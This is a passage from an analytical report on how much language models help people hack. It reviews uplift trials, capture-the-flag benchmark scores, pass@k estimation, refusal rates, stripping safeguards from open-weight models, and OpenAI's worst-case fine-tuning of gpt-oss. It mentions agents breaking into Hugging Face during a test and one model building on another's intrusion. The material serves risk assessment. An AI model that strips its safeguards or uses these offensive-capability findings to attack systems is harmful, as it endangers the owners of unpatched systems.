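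Still, the trial does rule out the possibility that chatbots let most people complete the harder chains, because RAND would easily have detected a difference of 50 percentage points or more. Ordinary people typing questions into the chatbots of 2025 still faced a high barrier to a difficult attack.

### Novices gain more, but from what?

Both trials found a larger improvement among the less skilled, though neither result was significant. A study of software reverse engineering, which means figuring out what a program does without its source code, found the same pattern more clearly. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, recorded 24 novices and 24 experts over 109 hours of work on two programs in the style of hacking competitions. With a language model, the rate at which novices understood the programs rose by 98%, which *Decompiling the Synergy* describes as matching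 the experts. Experts improved negligibly, according to a conference summary of Basque's work, and novices gained mainly from having the model summarize what each part of the program did. Attackers need this skill to find flaws, but defenders also need it to analyze malware, and breaking into a program takes more than understanding it.

A Hack The Box competition points in the same direction on a larger scale. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 958 human teams with 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams across all participants but only 1.69 times among the top 5%, and the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team. However, nobody assigned teams to use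 AI, and teams that set up an agent may be more committed to begin with. The ratio also tends to shrink as skill rises, because a team that already solves 60% of the challenges can't triple its score.

"Novice" means different things in these studies, which makes their results harder to combine. Meta's novices were technical employees, so they were probably more like RAND's technical participants than its novices. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a single newcomer to hacking, who used closed models through an agent framework for almost a year and found that this gave her an overview and a structure to start from. She co-wrote the paper and had about six years of experience running computer systems.

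Skill at hacking may matter less than skill at using the model. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied how people used an AI assistant at a 24-hour university competition with 17 newly written challenges. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study, and 38 of them left chat logs totaling 2,299 messages. Tang and colleagues write at one point that the assistant also offered open-source models, but every model they name belongs to Anthropic's closed Claude family. The study can show what people do with the help they get, but it can't measure uplift because there was no group without AI.

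Participants mostly handed the whole problem to the assistant. Before the competition, 80% said they would work with it by trial and error, and many expected to question its suggestions. In the logs, the most common approach was to paste in the challenge and ask for a solution. Participants rejected fewer than 1% of the commands the assistant proposed and typically returned a command's output within 23 seconds, which left little time to consider whether running it was a good idea. An expert who read some of the logs thought that people had become an interface between the model and the computer.

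Participants with more experience using AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. Of the participants who knew little about hacking competitions but a lot about using AI, 64% reached a middling or high score. Of those who knew little about either, 85% solved one challenge or none. The weakest teams often sent the same challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer, and succeeded only 13% of the time.

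Tang and colleagues draw a version of the conclusion that knowing how to use a chatbot can replace knowing how to hack, but their measure of AI expertise probably also reflects hacking skill. They counted how many security challenges a person said they had already solved with AI. Somebody who has solved more than ten is hardly a beginner at hacking, and past success at a task predicts future success well. People also competed in teams, so it wasn't always clear who deserved credit for a flag.

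People with little AI experience accounted for 91% of the errors caused by the model's safeguards. One had asked for a target's social security number. Agents running the same Claude models on the same challenges didn't have this problem, so many of the refusals were probably caused by how people phrased their requests. That would mean safeguards mostly slow down unskilled users, who also have the most to gain from a model that never refuses.

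### When the model works without the person

While the competition was running, Tang and colleagues gave the same 17 challenges to autonomous agents. The best one earned 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours of running time and cost about $95. That would have put it second among the human teams, most of which could use the same models in a chat window. The researchers concluded that people were often the bottleneck because they gave the model too little information and asked for the wrong things. Similarly, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models did better than novices with only the internet on nearly all tasks, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

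Human help improved the agent's results. Its developers returned to the five challenges it had failed and let a person give short hints or fix problems in its environment. The agent solved two more, which moved it into first place. In one case, it had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen on a machine without one, and a person then told it to read the code instead. People can help by recognizing when an approach is hopeless, but many novices lack the experience to do so.

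In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND gave the challenges from its trial to Claude Code instead of human participants. Claude Code is an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on the user's computer, and RAND used it with the models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. In the trial with people, almost nobody had finished the harder challenges, even with a chatbot and eight hours. The researchers gave Claude Code simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge, and intervened only when a process froze.

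RAND published the trial on May 28, 2026 and the retest on June 25, so the trial's reassuring result was out of date within four weeks. The retest used newer models and ran them as agents rather than as chatbots, so it can't show how much each change contributed to the different result. Running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges would separate the two effects.

RAND's title claims more than the retest measured, because no novices took part. The people who ran Claude Code had designed the study and could recognize a frozen process. Sperisen and colleagues argue that anyone able to install the program could do the same. This is plausible given how little the operators did, but confirming it would require a test with novices. The attempts were also not entirely independent. In one case a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so at least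 one of the quick, cheap solutions didn't start from scratch. The researchers present this as a warning that agents could build on other attackers' break-ins.

The targets were passive machines that nobody was defending. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge this and think future tests will need defenders who notice attacks and respond. Their conclusion that unskilled people may soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems is more cautious than the title and better supported by the evidence. That would still be a concern, because unpatched systems that nobody monitors are common.

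### What this says about open models

Meta's study, which used a model from July 2024, appears to be the only published controlled trial in which people used an open-weight model to hack something. Nobody seems to have published such a trial with an open-weight model from 2025 or 2026. RAND's two reports and the Claude results in Tang and colleagues' study cover closed models, either assisting people or working alone, so applying their results to open models requires some care.

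Refusals are the clearest difference between the trial's chatbots and open models. Some RAND participants lost time to refusals that a safety-stripped open model would not have made, so the trial probably understates how much such a model would have helped them if it were equally capable. But open models trail closed ones, which would have reduced their help. Matching the trial's chatbots would have taken an open model as good as GPT-5. AISI estimates that open models are only a few months behind, and if that gap holds, they should match the models in RAND's retest within months of it. The retest also depended on Claude Code, a finished product that spares a novice much of the setup an open model needs.

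The closest thing to a human study with a recent open model comes from the University of Virginia. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K2.5, an earlier model in the same line as Kimi K3, on ordinary university computers. They connected it to an older version of PentestGPT, a program that uses a language model to plan an attack and suggests one command at a time. A person typed in each command and returned the output, but wasn't allowed to choose actions, correct the model or change its plan. The experiment therefore measured the model's ability rather than the person's. It also can't measure uplift, because it had no comparison group of people working alone.

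The three targets were public practice machines. Kimi K2.5 broke into one and completed about half of the steps on each of the other two. Lovelace and colleagues had listed the steps for each machine beforehand from published solutions, and they credited a step only when the transcript held evidence that it had worked, not when the model merely claimed success. A newer, fully autonomous version of PentestGPT with Claude Opus 4.8 broke into all three. The researchers do not attribute the better result to the model alone, because the two systems differed in almost everything, and solutions to all three machines may have been in either model's training data.

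Anthropic's restrictions on hacking interrupted some early runs with Claude until the company approved Lovelace and colleagues for a program for security researchers. They needed no such approval for Kimi K2.5.

In the failed runs that the researchers could review, the open model had usually found evidence of a way in but never turned it into a definite plan to exploit it. They had suspected that it was forgetting its earlier findings, so they gave it a running record of them, which nearly tripled the time it spent thinking and didn't improve the results. An expert looking at the same output might have spotted the next step at once, as the human helpers did for the agent in Tang and colleagues' competition, but a novice probably would not have. If so, the open models of early 2026 may have been more useful to people who already knew how to hack than to novices, the reverse of what Meta and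 RAND found with chatbots. A trial could test this by letting participants overrule the model.

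## Open models on capture-the-flag challenges

In capture-the-flag exercises, open models usually work alone as agents. In 2024, the best open model solved 3 of 40 professional-level challenges in one widely used set. In July 2026, an open model solved 86% of almost the same set. Much of this improvement is probably real, but the later test also gave the model a much larger budget, and by then detailed solutions had been public for years.

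### Running an agent on a challenge

*An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) described an early automatic setup at New York University. For each attempt, the software started a container, an isolated virtual computer holding the challenge's files and common security tools. If the challenge involved attacking a server, a second container ran that server. The software then sent the model the challenge's name, category, point value, short description and list of files.

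The model responded by calling tools. One ran a command in the container, another created a file, and two translated compiled programs into something closer to readable code. The researchers offered the last two only for challenges about compiled programs, because models otherwise tried to use them on files that were already readable.

Another tool checked proposed flags. An attempt ended when the model found the flag, gave up, or used 30 rounds (a round is one message or tool call), or when the conversation no longer fit into its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The researchers added the option to give up to save money, after finding that models would keep generating messages that said, in different words, that they were stuck.

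Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had these tools. The open models in the study, Mixtral and DeepSeek Coder, had to reply with the flag itself or with a program that printed it. Comparing their scores with GPT-4's would therefore partly measure the effect of the tools.

### Three public sets of challenges

*InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks from picoCTF, a hacking competition for high school students. According to Zhang and colleagues, the set's creators took 3.5 minutes on average to solve a task.

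*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024), from the same New York University group, is harder. It has 200 challenges from the 2017 to 2023 rounds of CSAW, an annual university competition. The researchers started with 568 challenges and kept those that still worked when they checked them by hand. The challenges are worth between 1 and 500 points, depending on how difficult their creators thought they were.

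Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. It measures difficulty by first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took during the competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. First-solve time is more objective than point values, although the fastest team is not typical and different competitions attract different teams. Zhang and colleagues likened a challenge with the highest difficulty rating in the NYU set to a Cybench task that took the first team 45 minutes, so the NYU set probably has nothing as hard as Cybench's hardest tasks.

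Researchers don't always use every InterCode task, which affects the percentages. Some tasks need websites that have changed or disappeared, and others require the model to look at images. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, counted 91 working tasks, while Turtayev and colleagues used 85. Turtayev and colleagues compared their agent's 95% with the 72% scored by an earlier agent, EnIGMA, on all 100 tasks. If the 72 tasks EnIGMA solved were all among the 85, its score on the smaller set would be 85%. EnIGMA also had one attempt at each task, compared with five for the newer agent.

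### The open models of 2024

The original Cybench experiment gave each model one attempt per task and 15 steps to complete it. Tasks are also broken into subtasks, which are smaller questions that lead up to a flag, and the results include the share of these that each model solved.

| Model | Access | Tasks solved, of 40 | Subtasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 7 | 43.9% |
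| GPT-4o | Closed | 5 | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Closed | 4 | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | Closed | 4 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 3 | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Open | 3 | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 3 | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | Open | 2 | 8.2% |

Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so one lucky attempt could have changed the order of the lower-scoring models. The subtask scores separate these models better and show a clearer gap between the open models and most of the closed ones. No model solved a task that took the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, and for the open models the limit was 9 minutes.

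The open models did even worse on NYU CTF Bench, where each model had five attempts at every challenge. Mixtral and Llama solved none of the 200 challenges. GPT-4 solved 10, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 solved 8 each, as calculated from the percentages Shao and colleagues give for each category.

I doubt that this zero reflects ability alone. Llama 3 70B, the only size of Llama that the NYU software supported, solved two of the professional-level Cybench tasks with one attempt at each. Llama 3 and Mixtral could not call tools directly, as OpenAI's models could, so the NYU software had them write tool calls in a substitute format, whereas Cybench's agent asked for each command as ordinary text. The closed models gave up on some challenges and ran out of rounds on others, but every failure by the two open models was a wrong answer, which suggests they may hardly have used their tools.

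### What pass@k measures

The two experiments also counted success differently. The NYU researchers credited a model if any of its five attempts worked, while the main Cybench results were based on a single attempt per task. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of solving it at least once in five attempts, a measure called pass@5.

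Nobody knows a model's true chance of success, so researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, ran each task *n* times, counted the *c* successes, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 runs. There are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 56 of them contain no success, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the measured 20% into the earlier formula would give 67%. Over many repetitions of the experiment, the counting formula is right on average, while using the measured rate in the earlier formula gives a result that is too low.

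Researchers then average the result over all tasks. As with GPT-4's repeated attempts at the school-level exercises, the average usually rises much more slowly than in the 20% example. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (Nordio and Lotto, 2026) tested two of Google's small open Gemma 4 models on InterCode tasks. The larger one, E4B, solved 25% of the tasks in one attempt, 31% in two and 41% in five. With a 25% chance on every task, it would have solved 76% in five attempts. Five attempts also used about five times as much text as one.

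Developers and researchers choose very different values of *k*. Wei and colleagues list 5 for the NYU paper, 12 for OpenAI's tests of o3 and 30 for Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts at a task, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@30 is 79%.

### Turn limits and scaffolds

Wei and colleagues also varied the number of turns, from 10 to 30, for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. More turns raised its scores, but each increase helped less than the one before. The model often got stuck repeating the same command, and long runs could fill its context window.

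They found that an attacker with less than $36 of computing time could raise the model's InterCode performance by more than 40% over the baseline. The baseline was the model's score of 58% with one attempt per task, while the improved score allowed repeated attempts, so some of the gain comes from counting success more generously. Allowing repeated attempts is fair for a target that can be attacked again and again, but the gain doesn't mean that the model became 40% better at hacking.

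Turtayev and colleagues removed parts of their scaffold one at a time to see which ones mattered. Cutting the limit from 30 turns to 10 reduced the number of solved InterCode tasks from 81 to 77. Removing the feature that made the model reply in a fixed, machine-readable format reduced it to 73, almost as low as the 71 solved after replacing GPT-4o with the much smaller GPT-4o mini for most of the work. Because formatting had such a large effect, the zero scores for Llama and Mixtral in the NYU tests seem even less like a measure of hacking ability.

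The best scaffold also depends on the model. In a version of the Cybench experiment with three attempts per task, giving the agent a more interactive terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 20% but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10%. Using the same scaffold for every model keeps the conditions equal, but it can still favor some models.

Nordio and Lotto tried a scaffold that takes over after one ordinary attempt fails. One copy of the model plans, and another carries out each plan and reports back only a summary. This raised E4B's score to 39%, slightly more than four ordinary attempts achieved, with about 20% less text. For E2B, the smaller model, it was no better than retrying. Both models ran in less than 6 GB of memory, which many home computers have. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 InterCode tasks in the original 2023 test, roughly the range E4B reached by 2026, though the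 conditions differed.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Zhuo and colleagues tested models on all three sets with the same scaffold, 40 turns and one attempt per task. Their best open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 they had trained further on hacking exercises, solved 31.9%, a rate comparable to those of the open DeepSeek-V3 and Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Scores on Cybench alone vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested two open models from 2025 with ten attempts at each task. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick solved 17.5% of the tasks and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder solved 25%. In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer) reported a score of 86.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheaper open model in the same series as V4-Pro. It limited each attempt by cost instead of turns, stopping the model when its budget ran out.

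| Challenges | Open model | Conditions | Solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode, 36 tasks | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | One attempt, 20 turns | 58% | Wei and colleagues |
| InterCode | Gemma 4 E4B | One attempt | 25% | Nordio and Lotto |
| InterCode | Gemma 4 E4B | Best of 5 attempts | 41% | Nordio and Lotto |
| NYU CTF Bench, 200 tasks | Mixtral, Llama 3 70B | Best of 5 attempts | 0% | Shao and colleagues |
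| Cybench, 40 tasks | Llama 3.1 405B | One attempt, 15 steps | 7.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Cybench, 40 tasks | Qwen3-Coder | Best of 10 attempts | 25% | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| Cybench, 39 tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Average of 3 attempts, $0.75 each | 43.9% | Kassianik and colleagues |
| Cybench, 39 tasks | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Average of 3 attempts, $0.80 each | 76.1% | Kassianik and colleagues |
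| Cybench, 39 tasks | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Average of 3 attempts, $2.10 each | 86.4% | Kassianik and colleagues |

The improvement from Qwen3-Coder to DeepSeek V4 Flash is larger than the difference in their scores, because Qwen3-Coder's 25% allowed ten attempts and V4 Flash's 86.4% is an average over single attempts. But V4 Flash made about 145 tool calls per attempt, nearly ten times the 15 steps Zhang and colleagues allowed in 2024. A 2024 model might have done better with that many steps, though probably not much better, since models then tended to repeat the same steps.

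The spending limit may explain why V4-Pro did worse than the cheaper Flash in the table. V4-Pro cost about nine times as much per tool call and spent an average of 57 cents per attempt, with a limit of 75 cents, so many of its attempts probably ended because they ran out of money. The test doesn't show how V4-Pro would do with a larger budget.

Closed models in the same experiment ranged from 94.1% for GPT-5.5 to zero for Claude Fable 5, which refused all 117 attempts. Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so these scores don't measure ability alone. GPT-5.5's score corresponds to 110 successes and 7 refusals, so it succeeded on every attempt it didn't refuse. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 39 attempts and solved 77 of the other 78. Some of the refused attempts might have failed anyway. V4 Flash never refused, and it failed 16 of its 117 attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 76.2% with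 only five refusals, so V4 Flash beat at least one leading closed model on ability at this budget.

### Saturation and leaked solutions

Once the best models solve nearly every challenge in a benchmark, it can no longer measure how much they improve or how far they lead other models. Turtayev and colleagues reached that point on InterCode in December 2024, and the strongest closed models are now close to it on Cybench.

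Developers have partly moved to private challenges. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with 50 challenges from the security company Irregular and a limit of 1,000 commands per challenge. Beam's developers concluded that it could handle standard, familiar kinds of exploitation but not a difficult multi-step intrusion, and that it was about as capable as comparable open models. The UK's AI Security Institute also has a private set. Outsiders can't check how hard these challenges are.

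Leaks are a serious problem for public sets because players publish step-by-step write-ups of their solutions. Cybench had some protection at first because its tasks came from recent competitions. Nearly half of them came out after the training data of seven of the eight models ended, and nearly all the successful attempts were on tasks too new to be in the model's training data. That protection has expired, because the competitions' organizers published detailed write-ups that could be in the training data of a model trained in 2026.

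When Zhuo and colleagues gave models write-ups, with the flags removed, for challenges they were using to collect training data, the success rate rose by up to 64% in relative terms. A model trained on a write-up would probably benefit less than one given it while attempting the challenge.

It is hard to show that a particular score depends on leaked solutions. Claude 3 earned 1,500 points on the challenges from the 2022 CSAW final, more than the median human team's 1,321, but none on those from 2023. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2023 competition came after the model's training data ended. But GPT-4 scored 300 points in the 2023 qualifying round and none in either 2022 event. A single challenge can be worth 500 points, so a few lucky successes could explain both results.

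Turtayev and colleagues found more direct signs of memorization. An agent running on an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes got stuck and submitted flags from other tasks. In another case, an agent used a website address from a different task and found that task's flag there. The agent had no obvious way to know the address unless the model had seen the task set in training.

Researchers can check for leaks by asking a model for the answers without giving it any tools. Kassianik and colleagues did this with a public set of defensive exercises and found that some models could recover a substantial share of the answers. The same check on Cybench would catch memorized flags but not memorized methods. DeepSeek V4 Flash made 145 tool calls per attempt, which suggests that it did more than recite flags, though it may have remembered how some of the challenges worked.

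### What a captured flag shows

Every challenge in these sets can be solved, and the agent is usually told a lot about it. In NYU CTF Bench, the instructions include the problem's category and the relevant files. Cybench's creators wrote a working solution for each task to make sure it could be solved. An attacker looking at a company's software doesn't know whether it has a usable flaw, and may spend weeks on a program that has none. A captured flag therefore shows that a model can find and use a flaw in a small target where one is known to exist.

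Live competitions avoid part of the leak problem because organizers write new challenges for them. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, University of Warwick, July 2026) describes how teams now use AI in these competitions. In the 2026 qualifying round of the difficult international competition DiceCTF, models solved almost all the challenges about exploiting compiled programs. At Insomni'hack, the top team solved 27 of 30 challenges using AI. One of the three it missed required players to trick the organizers in person, and another was a video game on a physical console.

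Macaulay and colleagues also built an agent after the organizers of a beginners' competition told them that language models weren't much help. The agent solved twenty of the competition's challenges in under ten minutes.

They think models do best on the kinds of problems people have written about most. This would explain why models are surprisingly good at attacking web browsers, which is difficult for humans but covered by a lot of published research. Models still do poorly on challenges that need new mathematics or depend on the unusual logic of one application, but these become easier for them once someone publishes a write-up. New challenges may therefore still resemble published ones, and a model that solves them isn't necessarily good at finding new types of flaws.

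The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is limited. It comes mainly from observation, their own experience as players and three interviews. In some of these competitions, people chose the challenges and helped the models, so the results don't measure what an agent can do alone. The results also mostly concern the strongest models available, and the paper doesn't separate open models from closed ones.

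The spread of AI in competitions also makes it harder to build a successor to Cybench. First-solve times were useful because they measured how long a challenge took skilled people. In 2026, the fastest team may have used an agent, so its time would partly measure how hard the challenge was for another language model.

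## What changes when an open model is modified

Most of the open models in these hacking exercises ran as their developers had released them. An attacker who has the weights can modify the model first. Removing refusals makes the model help with attacks it would otherwise have declined, but doesn't let it exploit flaws it couldn't exploit before. Further training affects the model's skill.

### How often open models refuse

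Researchers removed the refusals from Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of Meta's Llama 2, within months of its release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, but highly motivated attackers are a concern. However, attackers may not need to remove the safeguards for technical hacking tasks.

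*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models respond to 430 security problems, most of them based on real, publicly known flaws. Each model received three separate requests per problem, 1,290 in total: to find and explain the flaw, to build a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and to build a working exploit. Of the three open models, GLM-5.3 refused none, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 5, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro refused 10. All of MiMo's refusals came from a filter at the company hosting it, which a private copy would not have, so the open models themselves refused 5 of 3,870 requests.

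Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit. Of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, 5,586 happened because the developer's filter stopped the request or passed it to a different model. The models themselves declined only 28 times, though they might have declined more often without the filters, since a model can't refuse a request that a filter has already intercepted. Still, most of the protection in this test came from software that would not be included if a developer published the weights.

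The open models could also do much of what they agreed to do. The researchers built automatic checks for 401 of the requests and classed some of those requests as risky, meaning that a correct answer would leave an attacker with little further work. The three open models succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky requests. Two closed models that sometimes complied, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 41% and 22%, and the other five closed models on none. Because a refusal counts as a failure, these figures show what a user gets from each model as its developer offers it, but are weak evidence of which model is more skilled.

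Refusals also hinder defenders. The five strictest closed models refused 28% to 62% of the requests Saebo and colleagues considered safe. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face found that closed models would not help with critical parts of its response, and moved the work to open models it hosted itself.

Government testers had a similar experience with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused one of AISI's shorter tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but too inconsistently to affect the evaluation much. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared K3, with its safeguards in place, to US closed models whose system-level safeguards the testers had arranged to have switched off. This is a fair way to compare skill, but K3 is the only one of these models that the public can use in the version tested.

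These requests were technical, and some could have come from a company testing its own software. An open model that never refuses such requests may still refuse an openly criminal one, such as a request for ransomware. Removing refusals probably matters more for malware and phishing than for hacking exercises, where refusals weren't lowering scores.

### Whether removing refusals costs ability

Removing a model's refusals can leave its general performance intact. This matters because a copy damaged by the process would be less dangerous than tests of the released version suggest. The best measurement comes from OpenAI, which tried to make its own open-weight model as dangerous as possible before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) produced a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and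 kept its performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

The researchers had OpenAI's own training tools and knew the model well, so their result shows what a skilled group can achieve. A copy altered and shared by a hobbyist may work less well, but an attacker can choose from many altered copies and needs only one good one.

A modified model can keep its test score and still change in other ways. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 with safety-stripped copies from a single maker, using a decision-making task that was unrelated to hacking and gave the models nothing to refuse. The original models made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing, so any difference between the copies and the originals was a side effect of the modification.

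Removing refusals made Gemma less confident in its decisions and Qwen more confident, and a loss of ability to follow instructions did not explain the changes. The experiment can't show whether the modified copies had lost skill, because neither they nor the originals showed any skill at the task.

The finding could matter for agents, because a less confident agent might abandon a promising approach early, and an overconfident one might keep repeating a useless approach or falsely report success. A safety-stripped model could therefore do somewhat better or worse at hacking than the original for reasons unrelated to refusals. This is speculation until someone tests many pairs of original and stripped models on the same hacking tasks.

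### Targets that allow another try

The second kind of change is an increase in skill. Wei and colleagues raised the InterCode score of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by more than 40% for under $36, without using a stronger model, an expert or extra information. They developed the improvements on one part of the tasks and kept the other 36 for the final test. The computing took the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end AI chip.

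The gain is relative to the baseline, so the success rate rose from 58% to at least 81%, or from 21 tasks to roughly 29. The attacker needed no knowledge of hacking, because the model improved itself and the flag showed when it had succeeded. Many real attacks also give a clear signal of success, such as access to a previously closed machine.

How much an attacker gains this way depends on the target. Wei and colleagues call a target non-stateful if every attempt can start from the same point, as with a program copied onto the attacker's own computer. A stateful target changes after a failed attempt. For example, a login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords, and a website may block the address an attack came from.

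For a target that allows retries, the relevant score is pass@k. The budget in this experiment covered up to 33 attempts at each of the 36 tasks, or about 1,200 runs at roughly 3 cents each. Agents that could draw on their earlier failures did better than agents that started fresh every time.

For a target that locks, only the first attempt counts, so the attacker has to make all improvements beforehand. This preparation took more time than retrying and helped less, with one round of further training and checking taking about seven of the eight hours. Allowing longer runs also helped, but only up to about 40 turns. The gain was therefore smaller than on targets that allow retries, although the model and the budget were the same.

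When Wei and colleagues trained the model for longer, it did better on its first attempt at the tasks it had practised on, but its answers became less varied. Retrying helps less when the answers are similar, so the longer training lowered the model's scores when it was allowed many attempts.

In practice the two kinds of target overlap. An attacker who can install the same software on their own machine can rehearse there and then attack the real system once. A lockout protects a particular account or company, so it does little to stop an attacker who doesn't care whom they hit. An agent with a 5% chance against each of 100 similar companies would still break into about five of them, even if every company blocked it after one failure.

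### Open models trained for security work

Wei and colleagues measured their gain on exercises for high school students. Zhuo and colleagues give a better idea of how training carries over to harder exercises, because they tested the same models on all three public sets of challenges before and after training. They removed the test challenges from the training material and scored one attempt per challenge.

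| Model | InterCode (91 tasks) | NYU CTF Bench (192 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before and after training | 41.8% → 53.8% | 1.6% → 4.2% | 5.0% → 10.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, before and after training | 60.4% → 71.4% | 2.6% → 5.7% | 12.5% → 17.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, before and after training | 65.9% → 83.5% | 4.7% → 10.4% | 5.0% → 17.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, open, no added training | 82.5% | 6.2% | 27.5% |
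| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, closed | 86.8% | 18.2% | 30.0% |

Training helped every model on every set. The largest model solved 76 tasks on InterCode after training, up from 60, 20 on NYU CTF Bench, up from 9, and 7 on Cybench, up from 2. Half of its 32 additional solutions came from InterCode, the easiest set. Its scores on the harder sets grew more in relative terms, but they started very low, and the trained model still failed about nine in ten of the NYU challenges.

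On Cybench, training raised the 32-billion-parameter model from two of the 40 tasks solved to seven, and the smaller 14-billion-parameter model from five to seven. The larger model's gain is probably less impressive than it looks. Its low score before training was most likely bad luck, since it did better than the smaller model on the other two sets.

On InterCode, the school-level set, the trained 32-billion-parameter model was as good as DeepSeek-V3 and almost as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a person looking only at those results would conclude that training had closed the gap. On Cybench, both of the other models solved far more than it did, although DeepSeek-V3 is much larger and had received no such training. Cyber-Zero-32B, an earlier attempt at such training by some of the same researchers, shows a similar pattern, with 82.4% on InterCode and 17.5% on Cybench.

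The researchers in this work trained models on hacking exercises to teach them security skills, the same way students learn them, and not to build attack tools. Any developer can publish a model trained this way. Wallace and colleagues note of their own study that a model can become better at attacks as a by-product of training for legitimate security work.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

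In their worst-case study, Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with far more money than Wei and colleagues had assumed. The attacker knows how to train models and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't afford to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b further on hacking exercises up to university level. They then tested it on professional-level exercises kept out of its training, and on five small cyber ranges, four of them easy.

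The score on professional exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss, including the one without refusals and the one with extra hacking training, scored higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on any test. The researchers also tried several other ways to raise the model's scores, and none added more than four percentage points. On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints.

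Removing refusals had no effect here because the released gpt-oss refused none of the hacking tests. This partly explains the contrast with OpenAI's biology results, where the released model refused many requests and the altered model did much better.

Most of the failures came from wasting time on slow commands, abandoning promising approaches too early, misusing tools, or guessing the answer instead of working it out, and had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to act as an agent, so the researchers weren't surprised that some additional practice on hacking exercises failed to fix these problems.

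The researchers also estimated how far an attacker could get by retrying. They fitted a curve to the measured scores:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ, with *m* = *k*ᵅ

This is the usual formula for repeated attempts, but with *k*, the actual number of attempts, replaced by *m*, the equivalent number of independent attempts. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and *m* equals *k*, but if α is less than 1, they tend to fail in the same way and each adds less to *m* than the last. With an α of 0.5, for instance, 367 attempts would be equivalent to about 19 independent ones. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional exercises.

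The researchers call this a naive estimate, and it extends the curve to far more attempts than most attackers would have the patience to make. Whether 367 attempts is a lot depends again on the target. Wallace and colleagues think a well-funded group could make that many when searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines. Against a live system, where hundreds of failed attempts would attract attention, they expect that number to deter attackers.

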